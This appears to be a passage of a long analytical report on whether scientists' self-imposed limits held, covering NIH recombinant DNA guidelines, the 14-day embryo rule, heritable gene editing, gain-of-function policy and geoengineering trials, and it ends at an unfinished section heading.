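In a *shotgun* experiment, a biologist cuts up all of an organism's DNA and clones the fragments without knowing what most of them contain. NIH was most worried about shotgun experiments with DNA from humans and other primates, because a fragment might contain a hidden virus that could infect people or a gene that would do harm in the wrong place.

| Version | What a shotgun experiment with primate DNA in K-12 required |
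|---|---|
| June 1976 | P4 with EK2, or P3 with EK3. Nobody had an EK3 strain, so in practice P4 |
| December 1978 | Lower containment, which no longer had to be P4 |
| January 1980 | In most cases P1 with ordinary K-12, after telling a local safety committee |
| July 1981 | Nothing, because NIH exempted nearly all work with K-12 |
| April 1982 | Still nothing, though NIH kept mandatory rules for riskier work |

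The early requirement affected the race to make human insulin in bacteria. Scientists could copy the insulin gene from human tissue, but unless the copy was at least 99 per cent pure, the guidelines treated the work like a shotgun experiment. In September 1978 Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard flew to Porton Down, a British military research centre, to use a P4 laboratory, but failed to clone the gene. Genentech, which Boyer had co-founded in 1976, worked with chemists who synthesized the gene chemically. Since they never handled human DNA, they did not need a P4 laboratory, and they were the first to make human insulin in bacteria.

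At UCSF, scientists cloning the rat insulin gene in early 1977 used a plasmid before NIH had certified it. They destroyed the clones and repeated the work with an approved plasmid. Yi treats the breach as a sign that the rules held up poorly against commercial competition. The breach was procedural, and nobody showed that the plasmid was dangerous, but it suggests that some scientists had begun to see the conditions as a formality.

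### Tests of the hazard

Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama and a member of the RAC, built the first EK2 strain, χ1776. Bile and sunlight damage the strain, and it cannot make its cell wall without a nutrient that is scarce in nature. His group fed it to rats and recovered no live cells. Curtiss had been among the more cautious scientists in 1974, but in April 1977 he wrote to Fredrickson that he now believed putting foreign DNA into K-12 posed essentially no danger to people. Because he had spent years trying to make the bacterium safe, his change of mind counts for more than the same opinion from a scientist who had disliked the rules from the start.

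The tests of χ1776 justified relaxing physical containment only for people who used χ1776, which grew slowly and was hard to work with. To let biologists return to ordinary K-12, NIH needed evidence about K-12 itself.

NIH got much of this evidence at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, where specialists in gut infections joined the molecular biologists. K-12 had been grown in laboratories since 1922 and had lost much of what a bacterium needs to live in people. Volunteers who swallowed it usually stopped excreting it within days. Researchers had also given K-12 genes that make other strains of *E. coli* dangerous, without producing a fully dangerous strain. To cause an epidemic, a gut bacterium has to survive the stomach, cling to the intestine, compete with the bacteria already there, do damage and spread to someone else. One added gene is unlikely to provide all of these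 abilities. According to Talbot, the workshop's consensus was that K-12 is harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA cannot turn it into a pathogen.

Some participants, including the microbiologist Richard Goldstein, objected to the official summary. They accepted that K-12 itself was unlikely to start an epidemic, but said the meeting had not agreed that its plasmids would stay out of wild bacteria. Bacteria that could not cause an epidemic might still harm a laboratory worker by making a hormone or toxin in the worker's gut for a few days.

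Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin at NIH ran the most direct test. They chose polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily but is not known to infect people. With Mark Israel and Hardy Chan, they cloned its DNA in weakened *E. coli* inside a P4 laboratory, gave the bacteria to mice by mouth or injection, and looked for antibodies that would show an infection. If cloning could turn a gut bacterium into a carrier of tumour viruses, this experiment had a good chance of showing it.

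They published the results in 1979. Bacteria carrying one copy of the viral DNA did not infect mice that ate them or were injected with them. The purified recombinant DNA was also harmless unless the researchers first cut the viral part free. But when they joined two copies of the viral DNA end to end, a mouse cell could assemble a complete polyoma genome from the pair. The purified DNA could then infect mice by injection, as could a bacterial virus carrying it. Even then, it was far less infectious than polyoma itself.

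NIH presented the polyoma study as reassuring. Critics such as Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon replied that the double copies had shown a new way for viral DNA to reach an animal, and that one mouse virus could not represent every gene someone might clone. Both readings are partly right. The results are strong evidence against the original fear that bacteria carrying a tumour virus's genes would be more dangerous than the virus, but much weaker evidence about the risks of bacteria that make a toxin or a hormone.

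In May 1977 opponents sued to stop the experiment, arguing that NIH had not properly studied its effects on the environment. A federal court refused the injunction in March 1978, according to Fredrickson's *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*. The guidelines had already made the study slow and expensive by requiring a P4 laboratory. Strict containment is reasonable when the hazard is unknown, but it can also delay the experiments needed to assess that hazard.

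### Congress, Cambridge and the companies

In 1977, while NIH was looking for evidence, members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA, some of which would have required licences or halted the research altogether. A committee of federal agencies recommended a law extending the guidelines to companies. The Carter administration drafted a bill to do this, which Senator Edward Kennedy introduced and then rewrote. NIH invited leading scientists to come and read parts of the early bills, including the heavy penalties, and Fredrickson says they soon lost their indifference. They and their professional societies lobbied hard, and legislators lost interest during 1977 and 1978. Two major bills got through committee, but neither reached a vote of the full House or Senate.

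In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted all recombinant DNA work at the P3 and P4 containment levels at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for six months while seven residents studied whether to allow it. They included a nurse, an engineer, a social worker and a former mayor who sold heating oil, and none of them had known anything about recombinant DNA. After more than 75 hours of testimony, they recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with a few added restrictions. The council agreed in February 1977. Several other towns and two states, New York and Maryland, also wrote the guidelines into law.

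The Cambridge decision is good evidence that the 1976 conditions were reasonable, because the residents had no grants or patents at stake and had heard from scientists on both sides. It doesn't directly show whether NIH was right to relax the conditions two years later.

For most companies the guidelines remained voluntary. From January 1980 NIH let companies register experiments, submit the membership of their safety committees, and ask for approval of cultures larger than ten litres. Talbot counted 51 companies that had registered their committees by 1983. NIH approved their plans to make insulin, growth hormone and interferon in bulk. Johnson reports in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (1982) that most companies had chosen to comply.

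This apparent success was an easy test of voluntary rules. By the time companies were ready to manufacture anything, NIH was relaxing the guidelines every few months. NIH had no power to punish a company that ignored them, and most of what it knew came from the companies themselves. The companies also had reasons to cooperate that might not apply elsewhere, since NIH's approval could reassure their neighbours and help persuade Congress that a law was unnecessary.

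### Evidence or pressure?

Fredrickson thought the guidelines needed changing within six months of their publication. The molecular biologists who wrote them had not consulted enough experts on infection, who could have told them how unlikely K-12 was to start an epidemic. He blamed lawsuits, hearings and the lack of a revision procedure for leaving the rules "practically frozen" for two and a half years. Berg came to believe that the feared hazards had not materialised, and pointed to decades of experiments without a reported accident.

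The historian Susan Wright disputes this account in *Molecular Politics*, which compares American and British policy between 1972 and 1982 and describes interest groups competing for control of the technology. In her view, scientists wanted to avoid legislation, both governments wanted their own laboratories and companies to stay competitive, and industry gained influence as the commercial prospects improved. The scientists then reached a consensus on safety at a few small meetings, including Falmouth, by focusing on whether K-12 could cause an epidemic. At an earlier meeting, in 1976, some of them had discussed how to reassure the public. They thought epidemics were the danger people feared most and the one scientists could most convincingly rule out. They had less to say about risks to laboratory workers.

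Sheldon Krimsky, a professor of urban policy who sat on the Cambridge board and later on the RAC, argued in *Genetic Alchemy* (1982) that molecular biologists had defined the problem as a technical one that they were best placed to judge. He also argued that policy had changed before the experiments that were supposed to justify the change.

The dates partly support Wright and Krimsky. The RAC began preparing a revision in January 1977 and met to work on it in May, before the Falmouth workshop. Scientists were citing the workshop's conclusions to Congress that summer, but the proceedings did not appear until May 1978. NIH issued the relaxed guidelines in December 1978. It proposed its formal risk-assessment programme in April 1979, and Rowe and Martin's results came out the same year. The first large relaxation therefore relied mainly on expert opinion about K-12 and on older studies, rather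 than on experiments designed to test the hazard.

Still, the information was new to the people who had written the rules. In 1975 they had guessed at how gut bacteria behave, and by 1977 they had asked specialists. Learning this from other scientists was a legitimate reason to change their minds, though it would have been better to ask before writing the guidelines.

NIH also relaxed the rules selectively. It went furthest for K-12, which scientists knew best and used in roughly 80 per cent of experiments, and kept controls on toxin genes, dangerous microbes and drug resistance. If commercial pressure had been the main influence, one would expect the rules to have disappeared altogether. In April 1981 the RAC considered a proposal by two prominent scientists, Allan Campbell and David Baltimore, who had helped to organise Asilomar, to turn the guidelines into a voluntary code without penalties.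 After months of argument, it voted 17 to 3 in February 1982 for a version by the microbiologist Susan Gottesman. This kept the guidelines mandatory for institutions with NIH money but replaced the outright bans with a requirement for prior review.

NIH let more outsiders take part as it relaxed the rules. Before the 1978 revision, it mailed its proposal and reasons to more than 2,500 people, received 170 responses and took part in a public hearing. The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) grew to 25 members, at least six of whom had to know about fields such as law, public health or the environment, and every local safety committee had to include at least two people from outside the institution. Anyone could propose a change, which the RAC then had to discuss in public. Given these procedures, NIH probably wasn't trying to weaken the rules without the public noticing, although it adopted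 some of them under pressure from the secretary of health, Joseph Califano.

Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, which was more independent because it did not fund the experiments, reached a similar conclusion in 1981. It found that the early fears of dangerous new microbes escaping were largely ill-founded, though the techniques were not "totally without risk", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Promise and challenge of genetics*.

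The safety record is also stronger evidence than in the nuclear case, because there have been many more trials. Talbot wrote in 1983 that thousands of laboratories had produced millions of clones without any demonstrated harm. If each clone had only a 3 in a million chance of causing noticeable harm, there would be about a 95 per cent chance that a million clones caused at least one case. But the rules kept scientists from making the most worrying clones, so the record provides little evidence about those. People also might not have noticed a small increase in a common illness.

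Other industrial countries relaxed their rules at about the same time. They may have done so because scientists everywhere were reading the same evidence, or because each government feared losing its biotechnology industry to the others. Wright is probably right that competition and the threat of legislation affected how fast NIH moved and which hazards it studied. She is less persuasive on why the rules became looser rather than stricter, since the main findings about K-12 supported looser rules and have held up. On balance, NIH *revised* the rules for K-12 *on evidence*, which was modest for the 1978 change and considerably better for the 1981 exemption. For experiments with other organisms, NIH relied more on analogy, and the critics' case is stronger.

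The caution does not seem to have set the research back much. The bioethicist LeRoy Walters, who served three terms on the RAC, estimates in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that Asilomar and the guidelines delayed the research by two or three years at most. He thinks some delay was prudent given what anyone knew in 1975. Fredrickson was more critical of the conference, and wrote that its restrictions had hampered efforts to determine the real risks.

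### The committee after 1982

Most of the RAC's original work was no longer needed, but the committee had found a new role in gene therapy, in which doctors put genes into patients to treat disease. In 1980 Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, had tried to treat two patients with an inherited blood disorder, one in Israel and one in Italy, without permission. NIH investigated and found that he had broken both its recombinant DNA guidelines and the federal rules protecting patients. It penalised his existing grants and restricted his ability to win new ones for three years. This is one of the few clear cases in which NIH punished a prominent scientist for breaking the guidelines.

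From the mid-1980s the RAC reviewed proposed gene therapy trials one at a time and in public. The first authorised trial began at NIH in 1990. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also had to approve each trial, but it reviewed them in private because companies' applications contained trade secrets.

In July 1996 NIH's director, Harold Varmus, proposed abolishing the RAC and leaving approval to the FDA (NIH, *Recombinant DNA Research*, 1996). After protests from the American Society for Microbiology and others, NIH kept a smaller committee that could discuss trials but no longer approve them, a change that took effect in October 1997. Avoiding two separate approvals was a sensible aim, but the public could no longer watch trials being approved.

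In September 1999, 18-year-old Jesse Gelsinger died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania after a severe immune reaction to the virus that carried the gene. He had a liver disorder that he was managing with diet and drugs. Investigators found that the researchers had not properly reported earlier side effects and had enrolled him even though his ammonia level was above the trial's limit. The trial's leader had founded a company with an interest in the technique, and the university owned shares in the company.

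NIH then checked whether other researchers had been reporting harm to patients as its guidelines required. It learned of 691 serious adverse events in trials using the same type of virus. Researchers had reported only 39 of these to NIH promptly, though some of the rest had gone to the FDA. Many of the patients were already very ill, so gene therapy did not necessarily cause the events. But researchers had widely disregarded a safety condition that was still in force, and NIH had not noticed until someone died.

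The government tightened its monitoring of trials and its rules on financial conflicts, and the RAC kept discussing new proposals in public. NIH stopped reviewing individual trials in 2019. By then, gene therapies were on the market and the FDA had experience judging them. NIH renamed the committee and asked it to advise on emerging biotechnologies instead.

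## Did later limits on embryo, gene-editing and virus research hold?

Biologists could test the hazard of recombinant DNA, so NIH could relax its rules based on evidence. Three later limits in biology have not been relaxed in this way. No experiment can show whether it is wrong to study a 15-day-old human embryo. Scientists can test gene editing in embryos, but the results have been discouraging. With viruses, the feared accident is so rare and so large that years without one are little evidence of safety.

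### Fourteen days

In 1982, four years after the first birth by in vitro fertilisation, the British government asked the philosopher Mary Warnock to chair a committee on the new techniques. Its 1984 report recommended that nobody keep a human embryo alive in a laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation. At about that point a line of cells called the primitive streak appears, and the embryo can no longer split into twins. The committee accepted that development is continuous and that no single stage is decisive, but thought the public needed a precise limit. Three of the sixteen members opposed all embryo research.

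Parliament put the limit into the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990. Scientists need a licence from a regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, for any research on embryos. The regulator cannot license anyone to keep an embryo past 14 days, or after the primitive streak appears if that happens sooner. Anyone who breaks this rule can be imprisoned for up to ten years.

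For a quarter of a century the 14-day limit barely restricted scientists. The Stanford law professor Henry Greely calls it "a truly academic issue" for most of its history, because nobody could keep an embryo alive outside the body for more than about seven days (Greely (2022), in *The 14-Day Embryo Rule*). The limit went from *untested* to *honoured* in 2016, when teams at Cambridge and at Rockefeller University in New York reached 12 or 13 days and stopped because of the rule. The New York team was following professional guidelines, since British law did not apply to it.

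Five years later the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many laboratories follow, took growing human embryos beyond 14 days off its list of forbidden experiments and set no new limit. It asked scientific bodies and regulators to hold public discussions. If the public supported longer experiments and local law allowed them, reviewers could then consider them one at a time.

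The society dropped its condition openly and gave reasons. The experiments had become possible, and they might help to explain early miscarriages and birth defects. The society had learned nothing new about the moral standing of an older embryo. Someone who saw 14 days as a compromise between respect for embryos and the benefits of research could reasonably accept a later date once the benefits became real. But the society's reasons don't address the view that an embryo acquires a new moral status at 14 days.

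Proposals to extend the 14-day limit rest mainly on what researchers need. Greely favours four or five weeks, because miscarried or aborted embryos from that period are very hard to obtain. In 2024 the British regulator proposed 28 days. In late 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body, found a strong case for extending the limit to at most 30 days under strict conditions. Sciencewise's *14-day Rule for Human Embryo Research* (2025) describes a UK-wide public dialogue that the council helped to run. Only Parliament can change the Act, and it has not done so.

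Scientists can now also avoid the limit by studying *embryo models*, structures that resemble a human embryo of about two weeks but involve no fertilisation. Several laboratories have built them from stem cells since 2023. The British regulator treats them as outside the Act, so researchers follow a voluntary code published in 2024. Under the code, a committee reviews each project and its proposed time limit. Australia's regulator decided that one early type of model counted as an embryo under Australian law. Starr (2026), in *What are the morally relevant features of stem-cell-based embryo models?*, presents a framework that the biologist Naomi Moris and colleagues developed for this research.

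The models spare real embryos, and they aren't accurate enough to make the 14-day rule meaningless. But if they improve, a scientist could study something nearly identical to a 20-day embryo while fully complying with an unchanged law that forbids studying the real thing.

### "Unless and until"

Heritable gene editing changes the DNA of sperm, eggs or embryos, so that a child is born with the change and can pass it on. In December 2015 the American, British and Chinese science academies convened a summit in Washington for scientists from several countries. The organisers concluded that it would be irresponsible to use the technique to make a baby "unless and until" the safety problems were resolved and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate. They also wanted regulators to oversee any use.

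Expert committees set up by the academies returned to the question in 2017 and 2020.

| | Safety | Public agreement | Acceptable uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 summit | Researchers resolve the safety and efficacy issues, weighing risks, benefits and alternatives | Broad societal consensus on the proposed use | None named |
| 2017 US academies' report | Credible data on risks and benefits before a trial, and follow-up over generations | Continuing reassessment, with broad public participation | Preventing serious disease where there is no reasonable alternative |
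| 2020 international commission | Proof that editors can make precise changes reliably, without unwanted ones | Extensive public dialogue before a country decides | At first, serious single-gene diseases, for couples with little or no other chance of a healthy child related to both |

The safety condition became more exact, and the 2020 commission said that nobody had met it. In studies that year, some edited embryos had lost large pieces of a chromosome, which supported the commission's conclusion.

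The 2017 report dropped the requirement for consensus. Regulators could now allow a trial while the public still disagreed, provided that public discussion continued, a condition that organisers can meet by holding meetings. The change can fairly be defended, because the summit had not said who would judge whether a consensus existed, or whether it had to be national or worldwide, and a literal reading might have blocked the technique for ever. But the committee could have proposed a vote in each country's legislature, which would have been easier to check.

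In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls, who had already been born. A third child from an edited embryo was born in 2019. He had tried to disable a gene called CCR5, which HIV uses to enter cells, because the girls' father carried the virus. The experiment failed even the looser test of 2017, because clinics could already prevent a father from passing on HIV by washing the sperm, and his edits did not reproduce the natural variant known to protect people.

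The summit's statement did not stop him, although his country's academy had helped convene the summit. Several foreign scientists knew of his plans or results beforehand but did not make them public, and nobody had made them responsible for doing so. In December 2019, a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan for practising medicine illegally. The court used a general law on medical practice because the Chinese rules against implanting edited embryos carried no serious penalty. China has since made implanting edited embryos a specific crime, punishable by up to seven years in prison.

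The safety condition has not been met, but it remains in force even after one scientist breached it. Other scientists condemned him, the state punished him, and a third summit in 2023 called heritable editing "unacceptable at this time".

The limit on heritable gene editing now faces commercial pressure. In 2025 a San Francisco company called Preventive announced it had raised about $30 million to study the technique, and at least two other start-ups had similar aims. Preventive has said it will not go beyond research unless it can show the technique is safe, but the company will be the first to judge whether it has met that condition. The Wall Street Journal reported that Preventive had looked at countries such as the United Arab Emirates, where the law might allow the work.

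In May 2025 three organisations representing gene therapy scientists and companies called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable gene editing. They had safety reasons, but they may also have wanted to protect ordinary gene therapy, which doesn't affect patients' descendants, from the scandal that another case like He Jiankui's would cause.

### Making viruses more dangerous

Some researchers alter a virus to learn which changes would let it spread or kill more easily. They aim to recognise a dangerous strain in nature early and prepare for it. Officials call this *gain-of-function* research, although the term also covers much harmless biology.

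In 2012 two teams published work showing that bird flu could become transmissible between mammals. Flu researchers had already agreed to a voluntary 60-day pause, which lasted a year before they ended it themselves. In 2014 staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent out live anthrax bacteria that they thought were dead, and workers at the Food and Drug Administration found forgotten vials of live smallpox virus in a cold room. Neither lapse involved gain-of-function research, but that autumn the government paused funding for work expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful. The pause affected 21 projects, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023).

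The government said it would use the pause to write a policy, and it did. In 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes NIH, adopted a review process and resumed funding. A panel from across the department would weigh a proposal's risks and benefits and ask whether a safer method could answer the same question. The panel's advice was not binding, and NIH or another funding agency would make the final decision.

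The panel reviewed only four proposals in more than seven years, three by September 2022 and a fourth by July 2025, all referred by NIH. Two of the first three were bird flu projects that the 2014 pause had stopped. By comparison, GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) reports that NIH told auditors it supported 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the dangerous microbes and toxins on a separate federal list. Most of that work does not make anything more dangerous, so the panel was never meant to review it all.

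The panel's reviews seem to have mattered, but there was a weakness in what triggered a review. According to GAO, researchers modified or removed parts of three of the four projects reviewed, and the fourth got no money. Britschgi (2025), in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research*, writes instead that the panel let almost every experiment proceed unchanged.

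A proposal went to the panel only if the funding agency "reasonably anticipated" that it would create, transfer or use an *enhanced potential pandemic pathogen*. A potential pandemic pathogen had to be likely both to spread uncontrollably among people and to cause serious illness or death. Natural viruses did not count as enhanced, however dangerous, and surveillance and vaccine development were also exempt. The official who decided whether a proposal met the test worked for the agency that wanted to fund the research. GAO found that the department had never explained what "reasonably anticipated" meant, so two officials could judge the same proposal differently.

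The best-known dispute over the definition concerned a grant that paid for work on bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. In one experiment, mice infected with an altered virus became sicker than mice infected with the original. NIH said in 2021 that the project had not needed the panel's review because nobody had shown that the bat viruses could infect people. It also said the bat viruses were too distantly related to the virus behind COVID-19 to have been its source. Critics said that such research was meant to find out whether a virus could infect people, so the definition excluded the cases that most needed a reviewer's judgement. The critics have the stronger argument about the definition, and it does not depend on what caused the pandemic.

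The 2014 pause broadly held, although Britschgi argues that the Wuhan work should have stopped too. The 2017 condition stayed in place but was largely untested, because the agencies that decided when to apply it had little reason to do so and seldom did.

Even a small chance of an accident can matter a great deal. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 projects each have a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of starting a pandemic that kills 10 million people. On average, they would cause 20,000 deaths a year, yet decades would probably pass without an accident to show the danger. The benefits are also uncertain. In 2026, GAO found no broad agreement on how far this research had directly led to vaccines or treatments.

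### The 2025 order and the 2026 ban

The pandemic and concern about Wuhan prompted the Biden administration to write a broader policy in May 2024. According to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), the policy would have sent more studies for special review, though fewer than an earlier draft would have. Britschgi reports that the Trump administration suspended the policy before it took effect.

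On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to suspend "dangerous gain-of-function" research and giving the White House science office until 2 September to write a permanent policy. In July NIH suspended 40 projects. Few involved viruses, and several involved bacteria and fungi that posed little risk to the public. The molecular biologist Richard Ebright, a longtime critic of gain-of-function research, accused NIH's virology staff of failing to report the dangerous projects in their own portfolios. He offered no direct proof, but it is hard to explain how these 40 projects could have been chosen as the most dangerous.

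The science office approved the policy on 20 July 2026, more than ten months after the September deadline. The policy (United States Government, 2026) forbids federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the research could also have "significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes include making a microbe more harmful, helping it to spread, changing which hosts it can infect and recreating an extinct one. The policy covers microbes without pandemic potential, including those that do not infect people. Purely computational research is mostly exempt.

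Research that only might produce one of these outcomes can go ahead once a new review body confirms that it is not prohibited. Scientists must declare in writing whether their work is covered, and the reviewers may audit up to a quarter of the declarations that work is not covered. A university that breaks the rules can lose its current grants and be barred from federal life sciences money for up to five years.

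This trigger is much stronger than the one in 2017, because someone outside the funding agency can now look for projects the agency missed. The reviewers still only make recommendations, and senior officials can ask for a faster review on national security grounds. The document also says that medical benefits should be weighed against the harms, so its ban is less absolute than its title suggests.

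How the policy applies depends almost entirely on what counts as a significant negative consequence. The document defines this as a "substantially negative outcome" for public health, farming, the economy, security or the environment, which clarifies very little. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology said that the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful work. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* quotes the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls, as saying that officials could apply the policy in ways that ranged "from too permissive to too restrictive".

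The government made its condition stricter without a decisive finding about the hazard, since nobody has established whether a laboratory accident caused COVID-19. The change is defensible as caution after a pandemic that killed millions, but harder to classify as *revised on evidence*. It is too early to say whether agencies will enforce the stricter condition. They were due to issue detailed guidance by mid-November 2026, and universities have until January 2027 to set up their own review committees. In September, flagged projects were still paused until NIH set its own requirements, according to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*.

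### What did law add?

The historians Aidinoff and Kaiser, in *We've Been Here Before*, argue that self-policing by scientists has not been enough to make powerful technologies safe. Some physicists refused Leo Szilard's request to stop publishing on fission, and he had no way to compel them. Professional promises have held a little better since 2012. Flu researchers kept to their pause, and the New York embryo team stopped at 13 days though no law required it. But in both cases scientists gave up a limited amount of work, and colleagues could easily check that they were following the rule.

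British law made the embryo limit harder to remove. After the stem cell society dropped its ban in 2021, British laboratories still had to stop at 14 days, and anyone who wants a longer limit has to persuade Parliament in public. In the United States, where no federal law sets such a limit, privately funded scientists in many states can go further if their institution agrees.

Law can also restrain people who don't depend on colleagues' approval or public grants. In 2016, a federal advisory board recommended that the rules on dangerous viruses cover research regardless of who funds it. Ten years later, US government policy still applies only to institutions that take federal money. According to the policy, stopping such research at other institutions will require a new law.

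But a law can be too rigid to work as a condition. Since late 2015, Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering any application to start a pregnancy with a gene-edited embryo, and it has kept renewing the ban through the yearly spending bill. While the ban lasts, no safety evidence could win approval for a trial. This has kept companies from trying the technique legally in the United States and given them a reason to look for a country with weaker regulators.

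## Have supporters of geoengineering research kept to their conditions?

Geoengineering means deliberately altering the planet on a large scale to counteract global warming. Many scientists who want to study it support research only on certain conditions, most of which they set early, when there was almost nothing to regulate. University researchers have mostly kept to them, and twice gave up experiments that posed almost no physical danger. Several companies never accepted the conditions and went ahead anyway. The most important conditions concern full-scale use, which nobody has attempted.

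### Reflecting sunlight and fertilising the sea

The most studied method would imitate the cooling effect of volcanic eruptions. When Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines erupted in 1991, it put about 10 million tonnes of sulphur into the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather. The sulphur formed tiny particles that reflected sunlight, and the Earth's surface cooled by about 0.5°C on average over the following year. Aircraft or balloons could release sulphur there deliberately, replacing the particles as they fell out after a year or two.

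The atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen, who had shared a Nobel Prize for work on the ozone layer, brought the idea into mainstream science with *Albedo Enhancement by Stratospheric Sulfur Injections* (Crutzen, 2006). Six months after the eruption, about 6 million tonnes of Pinatubo's sulphur were still in the stratosphere, with a cooling effect of 4.5 watts per square metre. Crutzen assumed that the effect was proportional to the amount of sulphur:

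4.5 ÷ 6 = 0.75 watts per square metre for each million tonnes

Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air warms the planet by about 4 watts per square metre, and cancelling that warming would take about 5.3 million tonnes of sulphur, constantly replenished. Crutzen put the cost at $25 billion for each million tonnes sent up. The particles would whiten the sky and damage the ozone layer somewhat. They might not correct changes in rainfall, and they would not stop carbon dioxide from acidifying the oceans.

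Ocean fertilisation would instead remove carbon dioxide from the air. In some seas plankton grow slowly because the water contains little iron. If a ship adds iron, the plankton multiply and take up carbon, and some of it sinks to the deep ocean when they die. How much stays there is uncertain. In 2009 Indian and German scientists fertilised about 300 square kilometres of the Southern Ocean in an experiment called LOHAFEX, but small animals ate much of the plankton that grew and little carbon sank.

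### The conditions

Crutzen wanted researchers to begin with computer models and move on to small outdoor tests only if the results were encouraging. He thought the method was mainly for a time of rapid warming, and that nobody should use it without "proven net advantages". He also insisted that politicians should not treat the method as an excuse for weak climate policies.

The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, set out fuller conditions in *Geoengineering the climate* (2009). That December, Rayner, Redgwell and colleagues sent Parliament five principles, later known as the Oxford Principles, in their *Memorandum on draft principles for the conduct of geoengineering research* (2009). In March 2010 about 200 scientists met at Asilomar, where biologists had discussed recombinant DNA in 1975. Guinnessy's *Asilomar meeting asks, what rules for geoengineering?* (2010) reports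 that the organisers said emissions cuts should be a priority, and KQED's *Geoengineering Report* (2010) lists the five recommendations that followed. In 2021 the US National Academies recommended a federal research programme costing $100 million to $200 million over five years, with conditions summarised in Lowry's *New Report Says U.S. Should Cautiously Pursue Solar Geoengineering Research* (2021).

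| | Emissions cuts | Openness | Assessment | Before anyone uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crutzen, 2006 | The preferred solution by far | Scientists build trust with the public | Models first, then small tests | Proven net advantages |
| Royal Society, 2009 | At least 50 per cent below 1990 levels by 2050 | Research as open as possible | Much better knowledge of side effects before large experiments | Governance in place, and a credible exit strategy |
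| Oxford Principles, 2009 | Not mentioned | Full disclosure and public participation | By a body independent of the researchers | Robust governance in place |
| Asilomar, 2010 | A priority | Open, cooperative research with public consultation | Repeated independent assessments | Governments clarify who oversees large-scale research |
| National Academies, 2021 | Geoengineering is no substitute for them | A public registry and public engagement | Permits and impact assessments for outdoor tests | Research not designed to advance deployment |

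Another of the Oxford Principles requires governments to regulate geoengineering as a public good. Its drafters accepted that companies might help, but argued in *The Oxford Principles* (Rayner, Heyward and colleagues, 2013) for a presumption against exclusive private control. They compared their principles to legal principles, which people have to interpret for each case. According to REF's *Guiding the Governance of Climate Geoengineering RD&D, Using the Oxford Principles*, researchers would have to explain at every "stage gate", such as the move from models to field trials, how they had addressed all five principles.

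The British government endorsed the principles, but nobody made them law. The National Academies' *Solar Geoengineering Research Governance* (2021) notes that no government or professional society had by then formally adopted a code of conduct for research on reflecting sunlight. Funders could withhold money from scientists who ignored the conditions, but nobody had an equivalent sanction against a company using its own money.

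### Two bathfuls of water

The first serious test was a British project called SPICE, or Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering. Its researchers planned to hang a kilometre-long hose from a balloon and pump 150 litres of water into the air over a deserted field to see how the balloon and hose would behave. The water could not have affected the climate.

The team announced the trial in mid-September 2011. Later that month the project's advisers had it postponed to allow more public discussion, according to Physics Today's *UK geoengineering project put on hold* (2011). One objection was that the work would distract politicians and scientists from cutting emissions.

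In May 2012 the project leader, Matthew Watson of the University of Bristol, announced that the partners had agreed to cancel the trial. His statement appears in an online discussion, Carana's *Geoengineering experiment cancelled amid patent row* (2012). One reason was that two people involved had applied for a patent on the delivery system before the project began, although the SPICE researchers had agreed to publish everything and not to profit from their results. Scientific American's *Canceled* identifies one of the two as Peter Davidson, a consultant who had advised the workshop that led to SPICE. The rest of the team learned of the application about a year into the project, according to SRM360's *SPICE*.

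Watson's other reason was that no international agreement governed such experiments. He thought the trial "somewhat premature", though he said that many colleagues disagreed. The published conditions were less strict than his and did not require him to wait. The Oxford Principles required governance before deployment, and the Royal Society required it before large-scale research with effects across borders.

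The engineer Stephen Salter replied in the same discussion that a patent doesn't stop anyone from doing research, and that the team could have learned a lot by pumping water up the hose without spraying it. He was right about the physical risk. But the patent raised the question of who would control the technology. The team had promised openness, and the cancellation is good evidence that they took that condition seriously.

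### A balloon that never flew

Harvard scientists led by Frank Keutsch and David Keith designed a later experiment, SCoPEx, to release up to 2 kilograms of a mineral such as chalk from a balloon about 20 kilometres up. Instruments would have measured how the particles spread and reacted. Mount Pinatubo's eruption released about five billion times that weight of sulphur.

Harvard set up an independent advisory committee in 2019. The first flight, planned for June 2021 from northern Sweden, would have tested only the equipment, without releasing particles. The Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people, objected in February 2021. It argued that the technology was too dangerous to develop and that nobody had consulted local people. The team followed the committee's advice to postpone the flight until after discussions in Sweden. Harvard ended the project in 2024 without a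 flight.

Harvard appointed the SCoPEx committee, which had no legal power, but the researchers followed its advice even though that meant giving up their experiment. In both SPICE and SCoPEx, the researchers kept to their conditions by stopping when they could not meet them.

Other university scientists were less open. In April 2024 a team from the University of Washington began spraying sea salt from a retired aircraft carrier in Alameda, California, to study how to brighten clouds. They had told few local people beforehand, and so had not given the public a real chance to take part in the decision. The city halted the work, and although its consultants found no significant health risk, the council voted in June not to let it resume.

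### Iron for sale

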